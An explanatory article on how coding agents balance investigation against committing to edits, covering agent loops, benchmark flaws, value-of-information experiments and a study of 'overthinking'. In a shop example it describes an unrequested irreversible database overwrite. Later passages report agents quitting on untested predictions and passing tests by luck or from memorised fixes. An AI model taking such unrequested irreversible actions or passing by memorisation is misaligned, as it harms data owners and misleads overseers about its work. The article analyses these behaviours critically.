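# When a coding agent should act and when it should keep investigating

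## What a coding agent does and where it commits

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands and edits and using the results to choose its next step. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two examples. A developer gives the agent a bug report or feature request, and the agent searches the code, changes it, runs tests and hands back the result, often without help. At every step it can either investigate further or act on what it already knows. An agent that acts too early may fix the wrong thing, and one that investigates for too long spends time and money on answers that no longer affect what it does. Researchers have measured both failures, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026, and have tried to correct them with added checks, instructions and further training.

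### The loop

The model only reads and writes text. A program around it, the scaffold (some papers say "harness"), supplies the tools and the opening instructions and runs the commands the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The scaffold combines its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a request to list a directory, or a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

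A run is one attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) treats a trajectory as a sequence of triples, each with a thought, an action and the action's result. It sorts the actions into eight kinds: exploring files, locating the relevant code, searching, reproducing the bug, generating a fix, running tests, refactoring and explaining. Some scaffolds cap the length of a run. Among the agents in the study, RepairAgent stops at 40 steps and OpenHands at 100. Unless the run reaches such a cap, the model alone decides when to stop.

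Each step makes later steps more expensive, because every call to the model includes the record so far and providers bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *d* more, *n* calls send *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per step, 20 calls send 580,000 tokens and 40 calls send 1,960,000, more than three times as many.

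Providers reduce this cost through prompt caching, in which they reuse the work already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt and charge less for it. The number of tokens processed stays the same, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, broke down the bills of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 bug-fixing tasks and found that, even at the discounted price, re-reading cached context was the largest cost in every phase. A file that the agent opens on its fifth step adds a small charge to every later step.

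Discarding context can increase the cost of a run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. Scaffolds still have to shorten the record eventually, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Codex and Claude Code both replace a long history with a summary, which can omit details from early in the run.

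### One bug report, from search to submission

Suppose a small online shop receives a bug report saying that its monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. The agent searches the code for anything related to months and finds a function, `month_range`, which returns the first and last day of a given month. It reads the function and sees that it returns the last day as midnight at the start of that day. It then reads the sales report code, which includes orders only up to that moment, so an order placed on the afternoon of 31 March is left out.

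The agent then looks for other code that uses `month_range` and finds the billing program, which already adds a day to the end date. It writes a short script that creates an order on the afternoon of 31 March and runs the report. The order is missing, so the agent has reproduced the bug. Everything it has done so far is investigation, which means gathering information without changing the product.

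The agent now leaves `month_range` alone and changes the report code so that it also adds the missing day. This source-code edit is its first commitment, meaning an action that changes the product or ends the work. The agent runs its script again, finds the order in the report, and runs the repository's tests for reports and billing. These are self-tests, which the agent runs itself and whose results it can see.

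The shop's live database still holds wrong totals for past months, and the repository contains a command that recalculates and overwrites them. Running it would be a different kind of commitment from editing the code, because reverting the edit would not bring the old totals back, and other people rely on those figures. Nobody has asked for the recalculation, so the agent should mention it to the developer and leave the database alone.

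The last commitment is submission, when the agent hands over its patch, the set of code changes it has made. In the automated test set-up that EvalScope documents, the agent does this by printing a completion marker followed by the patch. Submission may change nothing on disk, but the agent can't discover a mistake after it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but adds that these phases blend together. In the runs that Bai and colleagues divided into phases, exploring the code took 30% of the rounds, fixing it 34% and validating the fix 17%, and setup and closing down took the rest. Searching takes a larger share of the work on larger jobs. *LoLBench* (2026), which tested 28 agents on long proposals for big software systems, found that locating code used 52.4% of the new input tokens, verification 26.4% and editing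 19.8%.

### Acting too early and checking too long

A premature commitment is one that the agent makes before it has seen the evidence needed to justify it. In the shop, an agent might find `month_range`, notice the midnight problem and extend the range the function returns by a day. This would correct the sales report, but billing, which already adds a day, would start charging for the first day of the following month. One more search would have prevented this. If no other program had used `month_range`, the same edit would have worked by luck, but it would still have been premature because the agent lacked the evidence when it made the edit.

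Over-investigation means continuing to investigate when the result no longer improves enough to justify the effort. For example, an agent that has the right fix, has watched its script succeed and has passed both sets of tests gains nothing by running the tests three more times and reading the tax module.

A single run can be both too hasty and too cautious, so these errors are not two ends of one scale. The agent might change `month_range` on its third step, then rerun the report tests five times and read a dozen files about page layout without ever looking at billing. Judged by its step count, it would seem careful. An instruction to investigate more might only lengthen the useless part of this run, because the agent needed a specific search at the right moment.

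Long reasoning is different from investigation. Many current models write out private reasoning before they act, and Bolin shows that Codex stores it separately from tool calls. Reasoning works with what the model already has in front of it or remembers from training. It may suggest that another program depends on `month_range`, but the agent has to look at the repository to find out whether one does. In a run that Bai and colleagues followed round by round, the cost of planning came mostly from output tokens, the text that the model writes, while the cost of opening files and running tests came mostly from new input. A model can therefore reason at length and still commit too early, and a slow or expensive run is not necessarily a well-investigated one.

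### How much investigation is enough

No fixed number of steps suits every task. An agent has little to find out when a bug report includes an error message and the faulty line, and nearly everything to find out when the report says only "the totals are sometimes wrong". Checks also vary in length, from a text search that takes a moment to a full test suite that can take an hour. Mistakes vary in seriousness, from a misspelt heading to an error in a customer's invoice. A check is worth making if its result could change what the agent does next and the mistake it might prevent is serious enough to justify the time. Researchers have also formalized this trade-off as a decision problem.

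Much depends on whether the agent can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those whose effects one can only compensate for, and those that allow no compensation. In the shop, these might be reading a file, editing a file that has a saved earlier version, charging a customer twice (which calls for a refund and an apology), and deleting the only copy of the order history. Once the agent has taken an action of the third class, nothing it does later can remove the need for compensation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible, so its harm includes its later consequences as well as its immediate effects.

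Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind. Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo actions on databases, remote services or deployments. A step that is easy to undo needs little evidence to justify it, so an agent can reasonably try an edit on a private copy of the code to see what happens, but it would be reckless to experiment as readily on a live database.

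Most actions that agents take are reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, about half of them in software engineering. Claude rated only 0.8% of the calls irreversible, but it judged each one without seeing the rest of the run, so the figure is rough. The figure is also an average over every kind of work, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent whose whole job is to operate a live system takes irreversible actions.

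### SWE-bench and the resolution rate

Most experiments on coding agents use tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues (bug reports and requests) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task gives the agent the text of an issue and the repository as it was before the issue was fixed. The agent writes a patch, which the benchmark then checks with tests the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after the fix, and the other passes both before and after, to catch damage to other parts of the code. The resolution rate, which the SWE-bench leaderboard lists as "% Resolved", is the share of tasks whose final patch passes both sets.

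Hidden tests and self-tests can give different results. In the shop, the hasty agent's self-tests on the sales report all pass, but a hidden test on billing fails.

SWE-bench Verified is the version researchers have used most. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, three people to a task, for vague descriptions and unfair tests. They rejected 68.3%, and the final set has 500 tasks, all in Python. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. For longer work, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collects 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, and some of the problems would take a professional hours or days. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

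Scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 resolved from 2.7% to 28.3% of the tasks in a smaller SWE-bench set, depending on the program around it. The SWE-bench team therefore also runs models in a single minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

These benchmarks are nearly useless for ranking the best models. The top score on Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). OpenAI had stopped reporting its own results that February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. One task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so many correct repairs fail. OpenAI recommended Pro instead but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating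 signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

Experiments that compare the same agent with and without some change can still give useful results despite many bad tests, since both versions face the same ones. Memorised answers are a harder problem when studying when agents commit. Every leading model in OpenAI's February audit could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks. A model that has memorised the fix can edit immediately and pass, which will look like good judgement about when to act.

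Even with perfect tests and fresh tasks, a resolution rate could not show when an agent committed or on what evidence. A lucky guess and a well-supported repair count as the same success, and the score does not distinguish failures caused by editing too soon, using up the run's steps on reading, or being unable to write the fix.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured some of what the score leaves out. It compared 1,136 successful runs on Verified with other successful runs at the same tasks, and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", correct patches produced by a poor process. Of these 122 runs, 42 reached the answer through repeated, poorly planned attempts, 19 were short and checked nothing, and five explored the code at great length without clear direction. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of its successes were Lucky Passes. The label is imperfect,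 since 15 of the 122 runs had taken a valid but unusual route. It also doesn't establish what an agent knew when it made its first edit, which can only be determined by reading the trajectory more closely.

The same problem can arise in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes higher-reward behaviour more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that on tasks like those in SWE-bench, this teaches strategies for exploring and planning as well as for writing code, but if the reward depends only on the hidden tests, a lucky early edit gets the same reward as a justified one.

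## An experiment on whether one more check is worth its cost

Nobody can say exactly how much investigation a real bug report needs, so it is hard to prove that an agent did too much or too little. In a small artificial task, researchers can set the penalty for each check and calculate what an ideal agent would do. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) built three tasks with stated penalties. They tested whether a language model would check less when the penalties rose, and whether training would teach it to.

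### What a check is worth

Suppose a shop's prices come out wrong, and the agent thinks the fault is in either the tax function, with probability 0.7, or the shipping function, with probability 0.3. It can repair only one of them. A correct repair is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so repairing the tax function now is worth 0.7 on average. If the agent first ran a script that shows for certain which function is at fault, the repair would be worth 1. The script therefore adds 0.3, and the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

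A weaker check might leave the agent either 60% or 80% sure that the tax function is to blame. The agent would learn something, but it would repair the tax function in both cases, so the check is worth nothing.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. If *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action under beliefs *b*, and a check can give results *y* with probabilities *p*(*y*), then

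value of information = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*).

The agent should make the check if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Dong and colleagues used this rule to decide when an assistant should ask its user a question, with the model itself estimating the probabilities. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The method evaluates only the next question. Sometimes a check is worth making mainly because of what the agent could check afterward, and estimating that value requires a calculation over the whole sequence of checks.

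Ding and colleagues model the problem as a sequence of decisions. The environment has a hidden state, the facts that matter to the task but that the agent cannot see at the start. The agent begins with a prior, a probability for each possible state, and updates it to a posterior after each observation. At every step it can explore, which gives it another observation, or commit, which ends the run. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, multiplied by a discount for each check. With a discount of 0.9, a correct answer after three checks receives a reward of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

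The lowest score a wrong answer can receive under this scheme is zero, so an agent that corrupts a customer database would score no lower than one that submits nothing. The scheme therefore captures the waste from investigating too long better than the damage that committing too early can do.

### Pandora's box

The simplest of the three tasks is a variant of a problem from economics. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes Pandora facing several closed boxes, each holding a reward of unknown size. She pays a fee to open a box, and opening it may take time. When she stops, she keeps the best reward she has found.

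Weitzman proved that Pandora needs only one number for each box, its reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop once she has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every box still closed. If a box holds a prize *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs *c* and takes no time, its reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*. For example, a box that costs 10 to open and has an even chance of holding 100 has a reservation price of 80.

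The best option to investigate first can be the one worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Researching only the first is worth 55.5 and researching only the second is worth 19.7. Yet starting with the second is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first, because the second has a one-in-five chance of a saving so large that the company could skip the other project.

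In Ding and colleagues' version, exactly one box contains a prize, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor instead of charging a fee. The agent may also commit to a box without opening it, which Pandora cannot do. Ding and colleagues compare checking a box to writing a unit test for a suspected bug, and committing to a box to going ahead with the fix.

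With these changes, Weitzman's simple rule no longer applies. He assumed that the boxes were independent, but here finding one box empty makes all the others more likely to hold the prize. He warned that without independence the best strategy "could be very complicated". Even with independent boxes, the rule can fail if a box can be taken without opening it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows this with a student choosing between schools. If the student may accept a place without visiting, the best order of visits can depend on what the earlier visits revealed, so no fixed ranking of the schools is enough.

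### Working backwards through three boxes

With only three boxes, you can find the best policy by working backward from the end. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discount is 0.8 per check.

Suppose the agent has opened the most likely box and found it empty. The other two now have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Committing to the more likely one is worth 0.75. Checking it would show where the prize is, whatever the result, so a check is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This is more than 0.75, so the agent should check, and this position is worth 0.8.

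At the start, committing to the likeliest box is worth 0.6. If the agent checks that box first, it finds the prize with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches the position just described. Checking is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.736, so the agent should check.

Now let the discount fall to 0.5, so that each check halves the reward. After an empty first box, committing is worth 0.75 and another check only 0.5, so the agent would commit. A check at the start is then worth 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.45, less than the 0.6 from committing at once. The agent has the same information as before, but it should now commit without checking.

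Ding and colleagues also give a shorter rule, which is to commit when the posterior probability of the best box is greater than the discount. It gives the right answer in both of these cases but fails in others. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the discount is 0.5. Under the rule, the agent should check, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. But committing is worth 0.4, and checking is worth less. If the most likely box turns out to be empty, the other two are equally likely and the position is worth 0.5, so a check is worth 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35.

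The error comes from treating a check as though it always settled the matter. Let *q* be the probability of the best box, *γ* the discount and *W* the value of the position after that box turns out to be empty. Committing is at least as good as checking when *q* ≥ *γ*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*W*), which rearranges to

*q* ≥ *γW* / (1 − *γ* + *γW*).

With two boxes, finding one empty reveals where the prize is, so *W* = 1 and the threshold equals *γ*. With more boxes, *W* is usually smaller, and so is the threshold. In the last example the threshold is one third, which is below 0.4. The short rule can therefore make an agent check too often, but never too rarely. This doesn't affect the experimental results, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against the full backward calculation, which they give correctly in an appendix.

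### What the model did with three boxes

They gave 100 such problems, with varying discounts and probabilities, to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Without the probabilities in the prompt, the model followed the optimal policy in 23% of cases and averaged a reward of 0.476. With them, it followed the optimal policy in 94% of cases and averaged 0.625, close to the optimal policy's 0.649.

The 23% is a poor measure of the model's reasoning, because the model could not have identified the best policy without the probabilities. In one problem, the true probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount was 0.2. The uninformed model treated the three boxes as equally likely. It calculated that guessing was worth about 0.33 and checking first about 0.13, so it guessed, which was sensible given the information it had.

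A fairer test of reasoning keeps the probabilities in the prompt and switches off the model's written reasoning. The match rate then fell from 94% to 20%, so the model needed written reasoning as well as the probabilities. On the same problem, the model without reasoning checked the box with a 4% chance, then the box with a 68% chance, and then committed to the third. The two checks had reduced the reward for a correct guess to 0.04. With reasoning switched on, the model compared an expected reward of 0.68 for committing with 0.192 for checking, and committed immediately.

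Outside a toy problem, someone has to supply those probabilities, and a model's own confidence may be a bad source. In another of the three tasks, Qwen3-8B answered factual questions and could look up a document first, but each lookup reduced its reward. Its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues fitted a correction on separate questions, which cut the gap to 0.029. The model's reward was 0.293 with the corrected estimates and 0.283 without them. With reasoning switched off, it looked up a document for 97.7% of the questions and had the highest accuracy, 61.9%, but so many lookups reduced its reward to 0.244.

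### Reading a file in an unknown format

The third task is closer to programming. The agent gets the name of a data file and a question about its contents, such as which user has the highest score. To read the file correctly, the agent needs to know whether commas, semicolons or tabs separate the columns, whether the file uses single or double quotation marks, and whether to skip the first row. These options make twelve possible formats.

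The agent can run a unit test, which reveals one of the three facts, or it can write code that assumes a format and run it to see what happens. Each test and each run of code has its own discount. The agent commits only when it gives its final answer, so running code based on a wrong guess incurs that discount but does no lasting harm.

The filename gives clues, such as "_tsv", which makes tabs more likely. Of the 2,000 tasks, 1,400 are for training and 300 for the final evaluation. Ding and colleagues ran each task at four cost ratios, with a run of code costing as much as half a test, one test, two or four.

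A rough calculation shows why the ratio matters. Assume that the agent can guess each fact with 67% accuracy, so that it guesses all three correctly about 30% of the time. It could run all three tests and then the code, or it could run the code on its best guess and fall back on the tests if that failed. Let each test carry a discount of 0.8. If code costs the same as a test, guessing first is worth about 0.47 and testing first 0.41. If code costs as much as four tests, guessing first is worth about 0.18 and testing first 0.21. (This ignores any hints in the output of failed code.)

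To supply the probabilities, Ding and colleagues trained a separate predictor, a tiny language model with 4.4 million parameters, to estimate the format from the filename. It was right about 67% of the time. This was close to the best possible accuracy, because they had drawn the formats at random from distributions in which the most likely option had a probability of about 67%.

They then compared Qwen3-8B with and without the predictor's estimates, before and after reinforcement learning on the discounted reward. The averages over all four cost ratios were:

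| Version of the model | Turns | Unit tests | Code runs | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no estimates | 3.62 | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with estimates | 3.47 | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained, no estimates | 3.51 | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with estimates | 3.46 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

### Why training did not teach the model to adapt

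Without the estimates, the model always ran a unit test before any code, whatever the cost ratio. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for saving money on thousands of examples didn't change this, though it did reduce the average number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13. The versions with estimates sometimes ran code first, and did so less often as code became more expensive.

Ding and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach the model the link between filenames and formats, although the training examples contained it. The training method may be part of the reason. It ran each task eight times and reinforced the attempts that earned more than the others. The untrained model never ran code first on the test tasks, so training may have produced few or no attempts that did so and could be reinforced. Adding the estimates made even the untrained model try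 running code first, which gave training some of these attempts to reinforce.

Reward rose only 3.5%, from 0.259 to 0.268, and the gain came from the cases where running code cost no more than a test. The difference was 0.022 when code cost half as much as a test and 0.012 when the two cost the same, both statistically significant. The difference was not significant at the two higher ratios, which makes sense because testing first is often the right choice there. A fixed policy of running code first, using the predictor's estimates, did about as well as the trained model at every ratio except the highest. The advantage of adapting is that one agent can handle all the cost ratios.

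The estimates help only if they are good. Ding and colleagues tried a predictor with many of its estimates scrambled, and one that treated all formats as equally likely. In both cases the reward was 0.251, lower than the 0.259 of the trained model that had no estimates. When they made the predictor confidently wrong, the reward fell to 0.203, below even that of the untrained model. Telling a coding agent that a particular file is probably at fault could therefore do more harm than good if the estimate is unreliable.

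Even with good estimates, the trained model could make odd choices. In one published example, code carried the same penalty as four tests, and the model was about 85% sure of the column separator, 59% sure of the quotation mark and 61% sure about skipping a row. It tested the separator and the quotation mark first. If it was limited to two tests, it should have tested the quotation mark and the row skipping, because it was already fairly sure of the separator.

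The experiment also tested only one small model, on a synthetic task in which every test is perfectly reliable, the prompt states all the prices, and only a few formats are possible. Accuracy was so high that the results reveal little about premature answers. They mainly measure how much the model spent to reach the right answer.

A larger experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to stop. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 simulated management problems, such as ordering stock when demand is unknown. They solved each problem mathematically beforehand, then scored the model from 0 for a simple default policy to 1 for the best possible result. Training raised its average score on five families of problems from 0.204 to 0.815.

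The published examples include cases where the untrained model acted too early and where it investigated too long. In one, it acted after inspecting four of eight items, while the trained model inspected all eight and got a perfect score. In another, both models found the same leading option, but only the trained one stopped before the cost of further information outweighed the benefit. The two studies differ in model, tasks and scoring, so we can't tell from them why training worked better here. Shen and colleagues also found that missing information explained only a small part of the difficulty. When they revealed all the hidden numbers at the start, the untrained model still scored only 0.231. It had trouble planning over several periods, which a list of probabilities would not have fixed.

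The experiment doesn't show whether similar rewards would work on real repositories, where the right amount of investigation to train towards isn't known.

### Comparing an agent with the best possible policy

Comparing an agent's choices with an optimal policy helps separate bad decisions from bad luck. If another check would use more resources than it is worth, an agent can be right to commit at 60% confidence, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. A success rate would count that answer as a failure.

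The comparison can also show which kind of error a model makes. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 situations in which they could pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Testing was the wrong choice in 32 of these situations, but the models tested in 108 of the 224 decisions they made there. In 61 of those 108 decisions, the test had no expected benefit, like the weak check on the tax function. The models also sometimes skipped a test that was worth its fee or tested the wrong thing.

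*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) compares models with an optimal policy, step by step, in puzzles where the agent may read records before travelling back in time to change an event. Three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. This is the easy case, because a lone decision maker can always ignore what it reads and so is never worse off for reading it.

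Zhang then changed one rule so that the agent could no longer alter anything it had read about the past. Some records were now better left unread, but Haiku read them in 28% of attempts, Luna in 39% and Sonnet in 56%. Sonnet's success rate was 67%, against 91% for the optimal policy. The models seemed to understand the rule, because after reading such a record they usually either gave up the blocked change or predicted that it would fail, but they had not applied it before reading. A coding agent can face a similar problem when a check has a lasting effect, such as a test suite that also clears a shared database.

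All these comparisons required a complete list of the possible hidden states and their probabilities. Such a list is manageable for three boxes but doesn't exist for a repository with thousands of files, so studies of real bug reports have to judge an agent's investigation in other ways.

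## The 2025 study of reasoning in place of testing

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, would reason about what a command might do when they could simply run it. They had another model read and grade 4,018 full runs on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified (their results section gives 3,908). The runs came from 19 models of 2024 and early 2025, some of them reasoning models, all working in the OpenHands scaffold. The models included OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

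### Reasoning about the code or running it

The 2025 study describes a "reasoning-action dilemma", in which an agent must choose between running a command and reasoning about what it would show. Running a command takes time and lengthens the record. Reasoning alone avoids the wait, but one false belief about the repository can lead to errors in every later step. The study defines "overthinking" as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback. An agent can therefore think for a long time without overthinking, as long as it then checks its conclusions.

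The 2025 study found three patterns. In one, "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In the study's example, the agent is asked to add an option that skips certain checks. It writes a 20-step plan, expresses confidence in it and ends the run.

In "rogue actions", the agent issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement", it stops because it predicts that its fix will work or that the task is impossible. In one example, the agent gets a missing-file error and immediately apologises, writes that it needs outside help and quits.

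The study classifies rogue actions and premature disengagement as overthinking, but both are often ways of acting too early. Suppose the shop's agent edits `month_range` and, in the same message, edits the billing code to match. The billing edit is premature because the agent has not yet seen whether the first edit worked. Quitting is also a commitment, and an agent that quits based on a prediction has skipped an observation it could have made. In both cases the agent has treated its own reasoning as evidence. Even the agent in the example of analysis paralysis does this in the end, when it finishes on the basis of a plan it never carried out.

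Taking several actions at once isn't always premature. For example, reading three files together doesn't commit the agent to anything. The study's example of rogue actions is fairly mild, since the agent makes an edit and, without waiting, runs two commands to check it.

It is also hard to tell how much reasoning lay behind some of these actions, because OpenAI kept o1's reasoning private and the researchers could see only what o1 did. An agent that gives up after one error may have deliberated at length or hardly at all.

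### How a model graded the runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run and gave it a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 meant the agent always interacted with its environment, and a score of 4 to 7 meant it sometimes relied too much on reasoning. A score of 8 to 10 meant it quit early, issued several actions without waiting, or planned endlessly. The instructions did not include the word "overthinking", so the judge would not apply its own definition. The judge didn't see whether the patch had passed the hidden tests.

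The score does not measure over-investigation. In one example from the instructions, an agent applies the same failed fix three times. It scores 0 because it waited for the result each time, and the accompanying comment is "Stuck in a loop is good". An agent that reran the shop's report tests all afternoon would also score 0.

To validate the judge, four experts scored 20 randomly chosen runs. Cuadron and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the experts and the judge, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they calculated it from the average scores of only four models. With four models, a correlation of 0.8 means that the rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models, and a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. The experts also gave much higher scores, averaging between about 3 and 9, while the judge's averages were between about 0 and 4. These results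 are weak evidence that the judge can rank models and no evidence that it can grade a single run. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the models in the study, so it graded its own runs.

### Higher scores went with fewer resolved issues

Cuadron and colleagues then compared average scores with resolution rates, fitting one line to the reasoning models and another to the rest.

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
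|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.505 | 2.228 |
| Change in resolution rate per extra point of score | −7.9 percentage points | −15.9 percentage points |
| Share of variation the line accounts for (R²) | 0.892 | 0.839 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.010 |

The researchers suspect that the line is steeper for the other models because those models were not trained to handle long chains of reasoning. The fits look impressive, but each point is a model's average, which hides the differences between its runs. There are also only 15 points, nine for reasoning models and six for the others, and three of the nine are o1 at different settings.

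The reasoning models' average score was about 1.6 times that of the non-reasoning models (one passage in the paper gives "nearly three times"). The difference did not appear in every pair of models. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.28, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31.

More reasoning did not mean a higher score. o1 has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons, and it averaged 2.774 at low effort and 2.426 at high effort. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how often an agent acts without feedback than of how much it reasons.

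### Other explanations for the link

Hard tasks could produce both high scores and failures. An agent fixing a difficult bug runs into more errors, plans for longer and fails more often, even if the planning does no harm. The judge's instructions strengthen the connection between difficulty and high scores, because they describe rogue actions as happening after setbacks.

Since the regression compares models, differences in ability are an even more obvious explanation. A weak model may fail often and struggle to keep track of what is in the repository. In two families of models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smaller models tended to have higher overthinking scores. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures. If so, failure causes overthinking at least as much as the reverse.

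The score also partly measures failure. An agent that gives up without writing a fix gets at least an 8, and its run can't pass the hidden tests. The judge could tell that such a run had failed without seeing the test results. Refitting the lines without these runs would show how much they affect the fit, but the study doesn't include that analysis.

Part of the problem may have been the way o1 had to request tools. With native function calling, a model requests tools in a structured format instead of in ordinary text. Turning on function calling raised o1's resolution rate at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowered its score from 2.43 to 1.05. The model was the same, so a difference in ability can't explain the change. But a better format could improve both numbers without either affecting the other. On a different benchmark, function calling improved o1's multi-turn results only from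 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that it accounts for the whole gain.

### Two cheap runs instead of one expensive run

The study's best evidence comes from comparing several runs of the same model on the same task. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low effort up to four times per task and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score. The last column below shows how many tasks would have been resolved by always picking a successful run when there was one.

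| Strategy | Cost | Resolved | With perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-effort run | $1,400 | 29.1% | – |
| One low-effort run | $400 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Two low-effort runs | $800 | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Three low-effort runs | $1,200 | 30.3% | 38.0% |
| Four low-effort runs | $1,600 | 29.3% | 39.0% |

Two low-effort runs cost $800, 43% less than one high-effort run, and resolved 1.8 percentage points fewer tasks. The second low-effort run added 6.3 points for $400, or about $63 a point. Switching from one low-effort run to one high-effort run added 8.1 points for $1,000, or about $123 a point. The $800 covers only o1's runs, so having the judge read them would add to the cost.

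The paper's abstract reports a performance gain of almost 30% along with the 43% saving, but the two figures have different baselines. The gain is measured against one low-effort run, which was cheaper, and the saving against one high-effort run, which resolved more tasks.

From the table, we can estimate how often the score picked the successful run when only one of two succeeded. If each run resolves 21% of the tasks and 32% are resolved by at least one run, then both runs resolve 21 + 21 − 32 = 10%. Exactly one run resolves another 22%. Choosing at random would pick the successful run for half of these, for a total of 21%. Choosing by score resolved 27.3%, so it picked the successful run for 27.3 − 10 = 17.3 of the 22 percentage points, or about 79% of the time.

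This comparison improves on the regression because both runs came from the same model on the same task. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why the lower-scoring run was usually the successful one.

The study still doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. If one run gave up and the other produced a patch, the judge would favour the patch, but so would a simple rule that rejects empty submissions. The study doesn't compare the score with such a rule. The researchers also chose between finished runs rather than making any agent check more or reason less. Later comparisons of runs on the same task give more detail about what successful runs do differently.

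### What newer models do with more reasoning

These models are old, and even o1's best result is far below current scores on Verified. Researchers have tested several of the study's ideas on newer models, though mostly by changing the effort setting rather than repeating the original measurements.

*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security vulnerabilities by predicting inputs, tested whether reasoning can replace feedback. GLM-5.1 made 60 attempts at each effort level, with and without feedback. At low effort it succeeded 15 times with feedback and 4 times without. At high effort it succeeded 23 times with feedback and 11 times without. More reasoning made up for some of the missing feedback, but feedback still doubled the number of successes at high effort.

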